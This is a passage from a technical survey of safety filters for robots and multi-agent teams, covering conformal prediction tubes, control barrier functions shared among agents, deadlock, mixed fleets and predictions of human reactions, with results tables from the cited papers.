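Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, seek a probabilistic guarantee by accounting for prediction errors during planning. Their controller plans a path through the latent space and computes a tube around it that should contain the actual latent states. Conformal prediction gives an ellipsoid of possible prediction errors for each step. The planner propagates these ellipsoids along the path, taking into account the feedback that will correct deviations, and requires the whole tube to stay in the safe region.

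Under several premises, all latent states and inputs over T steps remain in their tubes with probability at least 1 − δ. The method calibrates each step at a miss rate of δ/T and adds up the risks. For δ = 10% and T = 20, this requires at least 199 calibration samples.

The error at each step must be exchangeable with the calibration errors, but it may not be, because the planner chooses which states the robot visits. The same problem arose when the cart's filter led it onto the sloping floor. Nath and colleagues calibrate on varied random runs and keep the tube inside an ellipsoid that holds most of the calibration data. This makes unexpectedly large errors less likely but does not make the errors exchangeable.

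The ellipsoids used in planning must also contain the ones that apply during the run. The planner computes its ellipsoids at the planned latent states, but the size of the error depends on the states the robot reaches. If the model is less accurate slightly off the planned path, the planned ellipsoid may be too small.

The guarantee also depends on the feedback controller working for every disturbance in the ellipsoids under linearised dynamics, a linear approximation of the network around the path. Because the network is nonlinear, the approximation error must either be negligible or also fit inside the tube.

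Even if all these premises hold, the theorem covers only latent states. A separate classifier decides which of them are safe, and Nath and colleagues calibrate it so that only a small share of new violating images would pass as safe. The theorem does not account for this classification error. If a violating state has the same latent state as a safe one, the classifier will pass it whenever it passes the safe one.

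The method nevertheless worked well in three simulated tasks, each with 35 random combinations of start and goal. The first constrained a joint of a two-link arm, the second constrained the height of a gripper carrying a cube, and the third required two arms to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation.

| Controller | Joint limit | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
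| Planner without constraints | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Latent reachability filter | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Planner with constraints but no tube | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| Planner with constraints and tube | 100 | 94 | 100 |

The gap between the last two rows indicates how much the error margins contribute. All 35 runs on the rope task were safe, which puts the violation rate below about 8% with 95% confidence. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope, but they used the planner without constraints or tubes, so the safety results come only from simulation.

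### Choosing the worst plausible prediction

The original latent filter averages V over the predicted outcomes, so, as with safety in expectation, it can approve actions that often fail. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the average with an opponent, as in the reachability game:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of min over f in F of E[V(z′)] }.

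Here F is a set of alternative predictions for the same latent state and action. Engineers can limit a disturbance in a physical model to, say, 1.5 m/s², but a latent state has no physical units, and a small change to it may produce a scene that could never occur. Seo and Bajcsy require each alternative to be close to the original prediction in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, and to rarely lead to latent states unlike those in the training data. They set both limits using conformal prediction on whole recorded runs. A neural network then acts as the adversary and learns to pick the most harmful prediction in the set.

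The first test of the method used a simulated car whose steering command randomly reversed direction. The failure rate was 11.4% with the averaging filter, 6.1% with a filter that used the worst of ten sampled predictions, and 3.8% with the new filter. Without the second condition, the opponent produced failures that could not happen, and the filter misclassified 38% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 3.7% for the full method.

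In a harder simulation, an arm slid one block onto another while the block's mass and friction varied from run to run. One controller failed in 54% of runs with no filter, 54% with the averaging filter, and 19% with the new filter. Its success rate rose from 44% to 73%. Without the second condition, the controller never completed the task. Some of the benefit remained when mass and friction were fixed, because details such as the block's exact tilt were still uncertain from the images. On a real arm, the new filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

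The calibration guarantees only that, with a chosen probability, the set F contains the true latent transitions of a new run, if that run resembles the recorded ones. The networks that play the game are approximate, and their training only penalizes the opponent for exceeding the limits of F, so the opponent can still exceed them. F also reflects the disturbances in the data, so transitions caused by a slippery zone that appears only after training could fall outside it.

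## Dividing a shared safety constraint among cooperating agents

With the filters described so far, one machine alone has to prevent a collision. When two approaching machines both run safety filters, both can brake, so they need less room. But the barrier condition then contains two commands, and each machine chooses only one of them. Engineers have to decide how much each machine must contribute and show that the contributions are together enough to prevent a collision.

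*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls control centralized if a central computer chooses all the agents' commands together, decentralized if each agent decides from its own sensor readings, and distributed if the agents also exchange messages. Many papers use the last two terms interchangeably.

### Two carts on one track

Suppose that two carts roll toward each other at speeds v₁ and v₂, with a gap p between them. The gap shrinks at the closing speed w = v₁ + v₂. Each cart can brake at up to 6 m/s², so w can fall by up to 12 m/s every second. A pairwise barrier is a barrier function of two agents' states. Here it is the gap that full braking by both carts would leave over:

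h = p − w²/(2·12).

At 12 m/s each, the carts need a gap of 24 m, 12 m for each to stop. Differentiating gives dh/dt = w((u₁ + u₂)/12 − 1), so with α(h) = h the barrier condition is

u₁ + u₂ ≥ 12(1 − h/w).

A decentralized filter assigns each cart a share θᵢ of this requirement. The shares are nonnegative and sum to one, and each cart enforces

uᵢ ≥ θᵢ·12(1 − h/w).

Adding the two inequalities gives back the joint condition, because θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. So h stays nonnegative if both carts meet their shares. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) proves the same for any number of agents and constraints. The shares can change during the run as long as they sum to 1 at each moment.

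With a gap of 40 m, h is 16 m and the carts' braking must total 4 m/s², so equal shares are 2 m/s² each. If the gap is 24 m, equal shares rise to 6 m/s² each, the most each cart's brakes can supply.

Equal shares can fail if the carts' brakes differ. If the second cart can brake at only 3 m/s², the barrier becomes h = p − w²/18 and the carts need 32 m. On the boundary, their braking must total 9 m/s², and an equal split would require 4.5 m/s² from the weaker cart. Shares proportional to braking capacity, two thirds and one third, require 6 and 3 m/s², which the carts can supply. The stronger cart stops first and then has to back away from the other. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) uses this proportional split for teams of different robots.

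### Conflicts between constraints

In larger teams, one agent can face several constraints at once. Suppose that a cart 3 m long stands on the track while two others approach it from opposite sides at 6 m/s, each with a gap of 2 m. Each outer cart needs 1.5 m between it and the middle cart if both use their full 6 m/s², so h is 0.5 m for each of these pairs. The outer carts are 7 m apart and need 6 m, so h is 1 m for that pair. All three pairwise barriers are positive, yet a collision is unavoidable because the outer carts need 3 m each to stop and there is only 4 m of free space between the three carts. Both barriers that involve the middle cart assume that it backs away at full acceleration, which it cannot do in both directions at once.

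Wu and colleagues prove that three robots on an open floor can also get into such a state, even though they can swerve. Their construction fails if a more cautious barrier counts on only half of each robot's braking, but it works again with four robots in a line. In general, any fixed reduction in the braking counted on fails for a large enough team.

Dividing a shared constraint can also make an agent's share conflict with its other constraints. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a drone flies at 1 m/s toward a second drone hovering 0.8 m ahead, with a person about 1.1 m beyond the second drone. The drones must accelerate apart at a combined 1 m/s², so equal shares require each to accelerate away from the other at 0.5 m/s². But to protect the person, the hovering drone must accelerate toward the first drone at 0.3 m/s² or more, so it cannot satisfy both requirements.

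The drones could still jointly satisfy every condition if the flying drone braked at 1.4 m/s² and the hovering drone accelerated toward it at 0.35 m/s². No division into nonnegative shares permits this, because even with a share of zero, the hovering drone may not accelerate toward the other one.

A filter for several agents can therefore fail at different levels:

| Situation | Each condition alone | All conditions together | Each agent meeting its own shares |
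|---|---|---|---|
| Two carts 24 m apart, 12 m/s each | possible | possible | possible |
| Drone between another drone and a person | possible | possible | impossible |
| Cart between two approaching carts | possible | impossible | impossible |

Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in a simulated warehouse with eight robots and four people. The robots could have met all conditions together at 94.4% of the states they visited, and every robot had a solution for its own shares at 92.4%. The conditions therefore conflicted at 5.6% of the states, and dividing them caused failures at another 2.0%.

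### Demand and supply

When a filter has no solution, a standard solver reports only that fact. Sah and Keshavan define a feasibility reserve that also measures the size of the shortfall. Write constraint k as

Σᵢ G_{k,i}uᵢ + b_k ≥ 0,

where G_{k,i} is the effect of agent i's input and b_k collects everything else, including α(h). If b_k is negative, the inputs must make up the difference, so −b_k is the demand. Now give the constraints nonnegative weights λ_k that sum to one. The reserve is

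M = min over λ of [ Σ_k λ_k b_k + Σᵢ max over uᵢ of (Σ_k λ_k G_{k,i})uᵢ ].

The second sum is the supply, the most the actuators can contribute to the weighted sum of the constraints. If the demand exceeds the supply for some weighting, no inputs can satisfy all the constraints. Sah and Keshavan also prove the converse, so the filter has a solution exactly when M ≥ 0.

For the three carts with α(h) = h, each pair made up of an outer cart and the middle cart has a demand of 5.5 m/s. With all the weight on one pair, the supply is 6 m/s, which is enough. With half the weight on each pair, the demand is still 5.5 m/s, but the middle cart's contributions cancel and the outer carts supply only 3 m/s, so the reserve is −2.5 m/s.

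Engineers often respond to infeasibility by tuning α. In the standard construction, including high-order barriers, α affects b_k but not G_{k,i}, so tuning can reduce the demand but cannot increase the supply. With α(h) = 10h, the demand of each pair in the example drops to 1 m/s and the reserve rises to 2 m/s. The filter now has a solution, but the collision is still unavoidable. As h falls toward zero, so does α(h), and the demand rises again. A positive reserve at one instant does not guarantee that the filter will have a solution later.

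Stronger actuators do not always help either. Suppose two vehicles can accelerate only in the direction they face, and they are drifting sideways into each other. Until they turn, neither can accelerate along the line between them, so the supply is zero however powerful their motors are.

The weights that minimise M also show which constraints conflict. Sah and Keshavan collected 52 conflicts from simulations with 6 to 16 vehicles. Dropping the constraint singled out by the weights restored feasibility in 94% of cases. Dropping the constraint between the closest pair, or the one with the lowest barrier value, did so in only 4% to 6%.

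### Choosing the shares

The same framework leads to a way of computing the best shares. Sah and Keshavan look for the division that leaves the worst-placed agent as much room as possible:

maximise t subject to t ≤ θ_{k,i}b_k + G_{k,i}uᵢ for every constraint k and every agent i in it,

where the shares of each constraint are nonnegative and sum to one, and every input respects its limits. This is a linear program if the limits are linear inequalities, such as a maximum acceleration along each axis. For the two carts with unequal brakes, on the boundary, it gives the shares of two thirds and one third.

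If the best t is nonnegative, a computer broadcasts the shares and each agent finds the nearest input that meets its share. If t is negative, as with the two drones, no division gives every agent a share it can meet. In that case, the agents apply the inputs from the linear program, which minimize the largest shortfall.

Optimised shares outperform simpler rules when agents have several neighbours. In one simulated state with eight vehicles and 25 constraints, three vehicles had no solution under equal shares, two had none under shares proportional to strength, and all eight had a solution under optimised shares.

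Sah and Keshavan then ran complete simulations in which 6 to 12 vehicles crossed a 5.2 by 5.2 m square. The vehicles could accelerate only along their heading, and their strengths differed by up to a factor of four. They tested each rule on the same 160 tasks.

| Division of constraints | Control steps without a solution | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
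| Proportional to strength | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Linear program | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

Even a centralized filter had no solution in 5.6% of steps, so the optimised shares removed nearly all of the additional infeasibility caused by decentralization. But 15% of the runs still violated the safety distance, because no choice of shares can help when the constraints have no joint solution.

The method is only partly decentralized, because the linear program needs the current state of every vehicle. In the simulations, the program ran 50 times a second with no message delays. Sah and Keshavan have not tested the method on hardware.

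### One barrier network for teams of any size

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) replaces handwritten pairwise barriers with a single neural network, h. It represents the team as a graph that links each agent to the agents and obstacles within its sensing range. Every agent evaluates h on its own neighbourhood. A second shared network, the policy, computes each agent's command from the same local information.

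A graph control barrier function h must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for each agent. Since h depends on the neighbours' positions, dh/dt also depends on their commands. The value of h must not jump when a neighbour enters or leaves the sensing range, so agents at the edge of the range must have no effect on it. The network uses attention weights to set each neighbour's influence. In tests, these weights fell to zero near the edge even though no training term required it.

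Zhang and colleagues prove that one such function can certify a team of any size. If every agent starts with h ≥ 0 and keeps satisfying the inequality, h stays nonnegative for every agent. The team is then safe, provided that no state in which all these values are nonnegative contains a collision. Team size does not matter because each inequality involves only one neighbourhood, and only a limited number of agents can fit in a neighbourhood while keeping their distance.

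Training tries to produce a function with these properties. The loss adds up three penalties, each with a small margin γ:

- max(0, γ − h) at states labelled safe
- max(0, γ + h) at states labelled unsafe
- max(0, γ − dh/dt − αh) at all sampled states

To label states, the computer simulates the current policy, for 32 steps in most tests. A state is labelled safe if no collision follows within that time and unsafe if it already contains a collision. Other states, such as those just before an unavoidable crash, stay unlabelled.

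Another loss term trains the policy toward the solution of a centralized quadratic program, which changes the goal-seeking commands as little as the current h permits. The earlier version of the method trained the policy toward the goal-seeking commands, so safety and progress competed. After training, each agent runs only the policy network and does not solve a quadratic program.

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with eight agents in about three hours, then tested it on up to 1,024. In two simulated settings with linear dynamics, more than 98% of the 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision, even among 128 obstacles. In complex settings with nonlinear dynamics, the success rate was a little over 55%, compared with less than 10% for the earlier version. The researchers also had eight small physical drones exchange positions.

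The theorem does not explain these measured success rates. It assumes that the trained network satisfies the required inequality at every state of every team, but the loss checks only sampled states and estimates dh/dt from one time step to the next. A table in the survey by Garg and colleagues accordingly lists learned certificates as having safety guarantees in theory but not in practice.

The reported rates are also percentages of agents that stay safe, not of runs without a collision. If 99% of 1,024 agents stay safe, about ten collide in a typical run. The policy relies on every neighbour using it too, so the theorem does not cover agents that behave differently.

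### Deadlock

Two carts that meet head-on under a perfect safety filter stop in front of each other. If each is still commanded to go forward, both stay there forever. No safety theorem rules out this deadlock, because the barriers remain nonnegative throughout. Garg and colleagues distinguish safety from liveness, which means that an agent eventually does something, such as reach its goal. In 2023 they listed guaranteeing both as an open problem.

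When Zhang and colleagues put more agents into the same space, a smaller share of those using their learned policy reached their goals, in large part because of deadlock. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded arrival kept that share near 100%, but its safety rate dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its agents learned to escape deadlocks by taking risks, whereas their own policy stays close to a simple goal-seeking controller that cannot resolve them. A handwritten pairwise filter with equal shares and a cautious α was about as safe as the learned policy, but far fewer agents reached their goals.

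Planning can reduce the problem before the filter has to act. In *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use the GCBF+ policy to carry out plans that visit several places in a given order. They found that an earlier planner sent agents along similar routes, causing crowding, deadlocks and collisions. Their planner generates more varied routes. They left obstacles out of their tests with many agents because GCBF+ is known to get stuck around them.

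### Mixed fleets

A warehouse may add new robot models long after engineers have designed its safety filter. According to Wu and colleagues, a new model can use an older model's barriers if it can produce every acceleration that the older model can. For robots with a fixed acceleration limit along each axis, this condition is also necessary. A heavy drone that cannot brake as hard as an older drone does not meet it.

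They simulated such a drone flying toward a goal while a person walked straight at it. When its barrier used the standard drone's braking strength and an α that made it brake late, the drone came too close to the person in 48% of encounters. It never came too close when the barrier used the drone's own braking strength.

Constraints can still conflict when the braking figures are correct. In the full warehouse, where people ignored the robots, violations occurred in 20% to 70% of the 40-second episodes, depending on the scenario, with the highest rate at 32 robots. In all the scenarios where violations were traced, each violation followed a conflict between constraints within the previous second. Among episodes with a violation, the median deepest intrusion was 10% to 17% of the required distance. Training a policy with the filter running made programs without a solution 18% to 41% less frequent,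 probably because the policy learned to avoid crowded situations.

*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends graph barriers to mixed fleets. Its network receives a description of how far each robot can change its velocity in every direction within a short time. This description depends on the robot's current state, because a car-like robot, for example, can turn quickly only while moving. Since the network receives this description rather than a model name, it can also handle robots that were absent from training.

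Kim and colleagues trained the network on eight robots of four types. In teams of 128 robots of the same types, 98.9% of the robots avoided every violation and 95.2% also reached their goals. When the researchers left car-like robots out of training but included them in the test teams, the average safety rate was about 86%. Networks that received only type labels did much worse. In the largest of these teams, the car-like robots' safety rate was about 42 percentage points lower with type labels.

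The network also controlled five physical robots, some of which moved under restrictions it had not seen in training. The safety theorem assumes that the learned safe set contains no collisions and that the commands always satisfy the barrier inequality. Kim and colleagues leave to future work how to guarantee that the agents avoid deadlock and that they stay safe when commands change only at fixed intervals.

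### Certificates that software can check

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, try to prove both safety and arrival. Each agent has a barrier hᵢ and a function Vᵢ that is zero at its goal and positive elsewhere. The conditions link each agent to its neighbours:

dhᵢ/dt ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ and dVᵢ/dt ≤ Σⱼ λᵢⱼVⱼ.

The coefficients between different agents are nonnegative, so when hᵢ reaches zero and the neighbours are safe, the right side of the barrier condition is nonnegative and hᵢ cannot fall further. The condition on Vᵢ is more permissive, since an agent may move away from its goal for a while if its neighbours are still far from theirs, for example to let them pass. The eigenvalues of the matrix of the λᵢⱼ must have negative real parts, which forces all the Vᵢ to shrink to zero. If the conditions hold everywhere, the agents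 cannot remain in a deadlock.

As with certificates for single machines, training alternates with a software search for counterexamples until none remain. The software checks a learned model in discrete time, so the barrier condition must hold with a margin of

½T(L_hL_x + L_h′)M_x + L_hε.

Here T is the time step, M_x is the highest speed at which the state can change, and ε is the model error. L_h, L_h′ and L_x are Lipschitz constants of the barrier, its rate of change and the dynamics. Zhou and colleagues measure ε as the largest error on a grid of states, so a guarantee for the real system would also need a bound on the error between grid points.

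Checking large systems takes too much computation, so a further theorem allows a new system to reuse the certificates of an old one. Each agent in the new system must correspond to a different agent in the old one, with the same dynamics and neighbours. The new system therefore cannot have more agents than the old one, so the theorem as stated does not allow scaling from small systems to large ones, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to do so. One of their simulations used four robots moving in formation around three obstacles, and another used a line of four vehicles.

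### Agents that join and leave

A vehicle that catches up with a line of others can make their constraints impossible to satisfy, even if every vehicle was safe a moment earlier, and an ordinary safety filter then has no solution. Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, aim for recoverable safety, meaning that a safe team stays safe and a team that has left its safe set is certain to return to it.

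They give each agent a function qᵢ that measures violation. It is zero in the agent's safe set and positive outside. Requiring every qᵢ to fall at every step would often be too strict. A car that is too close to the one ahead may be able to recover only if the car ahead speeds up and temporarily breaks its own limits. The condition therefore includes an allowance βᵢ:

qᵢ(next step) − qᵢ ≤ −Δᵢ + βᵢ, with Σᵢ βᵢ ≤ 0,

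where Δᵢ is positive whenever qᵢ is. One agent's violation may grow, but only if other agents make up for it. Summing over the team cancels the allowances, so the total violation keeps falling.

Functions of this kind may cover only a small region around normal operation. The filter extends this region by planning ahead. At each step, the agents compute a joint plan that minimises the total slack in its constraints. The plan must end where the functions qᵢ apply. Ohnemus and colleagues prove that the minimum total slack is itself a barrier function for the whole team. Once it reaches zero it stays there, and it converges to zero from a larger surrounding region. A second optimisation then picks the inputs closest to the proposed ones without using more slack. The proof assumes an exact model.

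When an agent asks to join or leave, the team computes a plan for the new arrangement and accepts the request only if the plan satisfies two certificates. The recovery certificate requires the plan to end close enough to safety for the team to return to it. The violation certificate requires every temporary violation during the plan to stay within limits each agent set in advance.

In simulation, two vehicles in a line each started out touching the one ahead, and every controller commanded full acceleration. The filter restored safe distances in lines of both 5 and 40 vehicles. When the vehicles shared the optimisation, the estimated computing time hardly grew with the size of the team, though the estimate leaves out communication.

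The hardware test used miniature race cars on a track. They had to stay 0.8 to 1.4 m apart and drive at 0.1 to 0.9 m/s, while their controllers had a target speed of 1.5 m/s. A fourth car approached a line of three at high speed and joined shortly before it would have hit the last car. About 12 seconds later, the leading car left the line, and it then rejoined at the back in the same way. Both times the cars broke their distance and speed limits but returned to safe operation without colliding. According to Ohnemus and colleagues, standard predictive filters would have had no solution in these situations.

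The experiment tested the filter but not the complete procedure. The researchers switched off the admission checks and accepted every request. Both certificates would have passed when the cars joined, but the functions qᵢ did not meet an assumption that the violation limits depend on. A central solver also computed all the cars' plans, so the experiment does not show whether the cars could have agreed on a plan in time by exchanging messages.

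## Agents whose behaviour is unknown

Splitting the braking between two carts protects them only if both brake as assigned. A pedestrian, a cyclist or another company's delivery robot does not run the shared filter, and nobody can assign it a share of the braking. The filter then needs some other assumption about what that agent will do, and what can be guaranteed depends on that assumption.

| Assumption about the other agent | Resulting guarantee |
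|---|---|
| It may do anything its actuators allow | No collision, whatever it does |
| It moves as a learned predictor says, within a calibrated error | No collision with a stated probability, if it behaves as it did in the data |
| It accepts part of the duty to avoid a collision | No collision, if it does its part |

### The other agent as an opponent

Under the worst-case assumption, the problem is again a reachability game, with the other agent replacing the disturbance as the opponent. If the two agents cooperate, both choose their actions to keep the margin large. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) uses the term backward reachable tube for the states from which the opponent can force a collision.

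Suppose again that two carts roll toward each other at 12 m/s each, so the closing speed w is 24 m/s. If both brake fully, they need a gap of 24 m. If the oncoming cart holds its speed, this cart has to bring w to zero alone. It stops after two seconds, and after two more it is rolling backward as fast as the other rolls forward. Over those four seconds the gap shrinks by 24²/(2·6) = 48 m. If this cart could not reverse, the other would eventually hit it, however large the initial gap.

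An oncoming cart that can speed up by at most b m/s² has the same effect as the residual d. At worst, the closing speed falls by only 6 − b m/s each second, so the required gap is w²/(2(6 − b)).

| Oncoming cart | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes fully | 24 m |
| Holds its speed | 48 m |
| May accelerate at up to 3 m/s² | 96 m |
| May accelerate at up to 6 m/s² | no gap is enough |

A speed limit makes the last two cases less severe. If the oncoming cart's top speed is 12 m/s, the worst it can do is hold that speed, so 48 m is enough as long as this cart has free track behind it.

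Worst-case assumptions often leave a planner with no solution on real roads or make it drive far too cautiously (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*). For example, a car that allowed for every oncoming driver to swerve into its path could hardly use a two-lane road.

### Two opponents at once

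The cart caught between two approaching carts could have avoided either one alone but not both. If the outer carts never brake, extra room does not prevent a collision. For example, if they hold 12 m/s, a middle cart that starts at rest needs only 12 m to escape either one alone, but with both approaching it will be hit even if it starts 100 m from each.

The two calculations rely on different commands for the same motor. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) gives this as the reason its exact method for combining separately computed sets requires that the subsystems share no controls. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), such decompositions work for many single machines but not for multi-agent systems in general, because the safety requirement depends on the agents' joint state. Verification also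 requires a mathematical model of every agent and of their interactions.

The joint game also quickly becomes too large to solve on a grid. For two vehicles at constant speed, the relative state has three variables, two for position and one for heading. A third vehicle adds three more, which, with 100 points per variable, raises the number of grid points from a million to a trillion.

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, studied this problem for air taxis that turn slowly and cannot stop in flight. When speeds vary, the relative state of two aircraft has five variables, and a graphics processor computed the cooperative value function within an hour. Three aircraft would need nine. In a simulation, two aircraft with filters passed each other safely. When a third joined, every pair started inside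 its pairwise safe set and all three tried to avoid each other, but they still came closer together than the limit allowed. Reachability researchers call such a state a "leaky corner". The collision avoidance systems on today's airliners assume that a conflict involves only two aircraft, and rely on earlier planning to make this true.

Choi and colleagues rule out some of these conflicts by combining the cooperative and the worst-case game. They define a conflict range, beyond which an aircraft can keep its distance from another whatever the other does. If an aircraft has at most one neighbour within this range, and the two can still avoid each other by cooperating, then they can coordinate while the others keep clear of the first aircraft. This argument establishes safety for one aircraft at a time, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that its neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with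 one another.

The reported conflict range for air taxis, 4,600 feet (1.4 km), also looks too short for its definition, given a required separation of 2,200 feet (670 m). If two taxis approach head-on from 1.4 km apart, each at the nominal 57 m/s, and only one turns, at its limit of 0.1 rad/s, they come within about 400 m of each other.

In practice, each aircraft's filter handles only its most urgent neighbour, and reinforcement learning trains the aircraft to avoid having several neighbours within the conflict range. This combination reduced conflicts in simulated air traffic and in experiments with small drones but gives no guarantee for the group.

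Other recent methods also give no worst-case proof for many agents. *NeHMO* (2025) trains neural value functions for pairs of robot arms, so it does not by itself resolve conflicts among three arms. Feng and colleagues trained a network on the joint game of two pursuers and one evader, which has ten state variables and would take 10²⁰ points to solve on a grid. Their network can have the same errors as any other learned value function.

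*Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (2025) proves that its agents, by repeatedly adjusting their plans to each other, reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in finitely many steps, meaning that no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its plan alone. The method uses predicted reachable sets in the cost function for each plan, so the equilibrium theorem does not by itself exclude collisions. The theorem also does not cover a pedestrian who does not follow this procedure.

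### Predicted agents

Most people are not trying to cause a collision, so a filter that bounds their likely movements can leave less room around them than one that assumes the worst case. In *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) give each neighbour a simple motion model and treat the movement it doesn't predict as a residual. A Gaussian process that also models correlations between the residual's components predicts a box containing the next residual with probability 1 − δ. The filter enforces the barrier condition for every residual in the box and is still a quadratic program.

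The method still assumes that the robot's acceleration can exceed anything else that changes the relative velocity, including the other agent's acceleration. Without that advantage, no gap between the two carts was large enough either.

The theorem guarantees collision avoidance with probability at least 1 − δ, but its proof applies the box to a single step, so the guarantee does not cover a whole run. In 1,000 simulated runs with δ = 5% and 3 to 12 other agents, about half of which ignored everyone else, the robot collided in 1.5% of runs, compared with 15% for a filter that assumed the simple model was correct. In runs without a collision, the robot kept about the same distance in both cases.

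Cheng and colleagues describe the Gaussian assumption as strong and leave behaviour with several distinct options to future work. If a pedestrian might pass on the left or the right, a Gaussian prediction is centred between the two paths, where the pedestrian is unlikely to walk.

Conformal prediction does not need the Gaussian assumption. The score is a person's greatest distance from the predicted path during a run. Calibration on recorded runs gives a radius r, which the robot adds to the distance it must keep from that path. The guarantee covers a whole run if that run is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

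### When people react to the robot

Both approaches learn from data recorded with an earlier controller. A new controller can take the robot to states missing from those data, as happened to the cart on the sloping floor. People also react to what the robot does. For example, a pedestrian may wait for a fast car but step out in front of a slow one. If a large radius makes the car slow down, the radius has changed the behaviour it was meant to cover, and recalibrating can change that behaviour again.

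*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would react to each robot plan, then recomputes the prediction sets and refines the plan. The guarantee can hold for a real crowd only if the simulated people react as real people do.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. Each change in the radius alters people's behaviour, which changes the next calibrated radius. Suppose a 1 m change in one radius changes the next by at most k metres. If k is below 1, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most k, and the radius converges to a value that matches the behaviour it causes. The probability guarantee holds at this fixed point but not in the rounds before it.

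The condition on k can fail when people choose between distinct options. Suppose some pedestrians step 2 m off their predicted path and the rest follow it closely. A 90% radius is then close to zero if 9% step off, but 2 m if 11% do. If 11% step off when the car uses the small radius and 9% when it uses the large one, plain recalibration alternates between the two radii forever. Binny and Dixit smooth their updates, which makes the swings smaller but cannot produce a matching radius if none exists.

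They tested the method on simulated vehicles, comparing one large calibration with four smaller rounds that used the same total amount of calibration data. In the test with two vehicles, only one allowed for prediction errors, while in the test with three, all did. The table gives the percentage of predictions that missed, with the permitted percentage in brackets.

| Test and calibration | Missed predictions | Collisions | Goal reached safely |
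|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, once | 0.3% (15%) | 0 | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, repeated | 12.4% (15%) | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, repeated with retraining | 4.1% (15%) | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, once | 40.4% (10%) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, repeated | 11.0% (10%) | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles, repeated with retraining | 7.1% (10%) | 0 | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes causing deadlock, and far too optimistic with three, so reactions can push the error in either direction. Repeating the calibration helped most when the researchers also retrained the predictor in each round. Without retraining, the miss rate in the three-vehicle test slightly exceeded the permitted limit, and the radii began to change again when the rounds continued, so the fixed point was unstable.

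To keep every round safe, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, limit how much the robot's behaviour changes at once. They assume a known constant β that bounds how far other agents' paths can shift when the robot's inputs change by one unit. If q is the radius calibrated under the old plan, the radius for the new plan must satisfy

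r_new ≥ q + β·(largest change in the robot's inputs).

The last term covers the worst reaction to the new plan. Their theorem guarantees that, if the planner finds a solution, the next run is safe with probability at least 1 − η, with a chosen confidence in the calibration data. The first round needs a radius already known to be safe.

The new plan depends on the new radius, so r_new appears on both sides of the inequality. If κ bounds how many metres other agents' paths can shift per metre of change in the radius, and q is below the old radius r, the smallest radius sure to satisfy the inequality is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation with six drones, κ was 0.6 and the first radius was 8 m. Calibration gave q = 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6·8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After a few more rounds, the radius was about 1 m.

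In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. The new method, which includes the extra term, kept its coverage at the 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 m. In the early rounds, recalibration without the extra term covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths, and a fixed radius of 0.54 m did no better.

The drone test provides less evidence about safety, because no method caused a collision and the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used the largest of the five neighbours' radii to cover all five at once. This gives 90% coverage for each neighbour, but the misses may occur in different runs, so the guarantee for all five is only 50%. The drone test did not meet their convergence theorem's requirement that κ be below one third, but the radius settled anyway.

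The constant β is the hardest assumption to justify for people. A pedestrian may switch between crossing and waiting after a tiny change in the car's speed, which shifts their path by metres, and no moderate β allows for such a large shift. The method also needs many repetitions of the same encounter, 1,000 per round for the car and 200 for the drones, and each may fail with up to 10% probability. These runs can be done in a simulator but not on a public road.

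### Learned shares of the duty

Drivers rarely plan for the worst case, because they expect others to help avoid a collision. For machines, behavioural contracts could specify in advance what each must do to help. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* notes that these contracts scale better than barrier functions but require every designer to resolve conflicts in the same way. With human drivers, researchers have to infer from people's behaviour how they divide these duties.

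Cosner, Chen and colleagues start with equal shares of the barrier condition and add an adjustment γᵢ for each of N agents:

(effect of uᵢ on dh/dt) + (α(h) + drift)/N ≥ γᵢ, with Σᵢ γᵢ ≥ 0.

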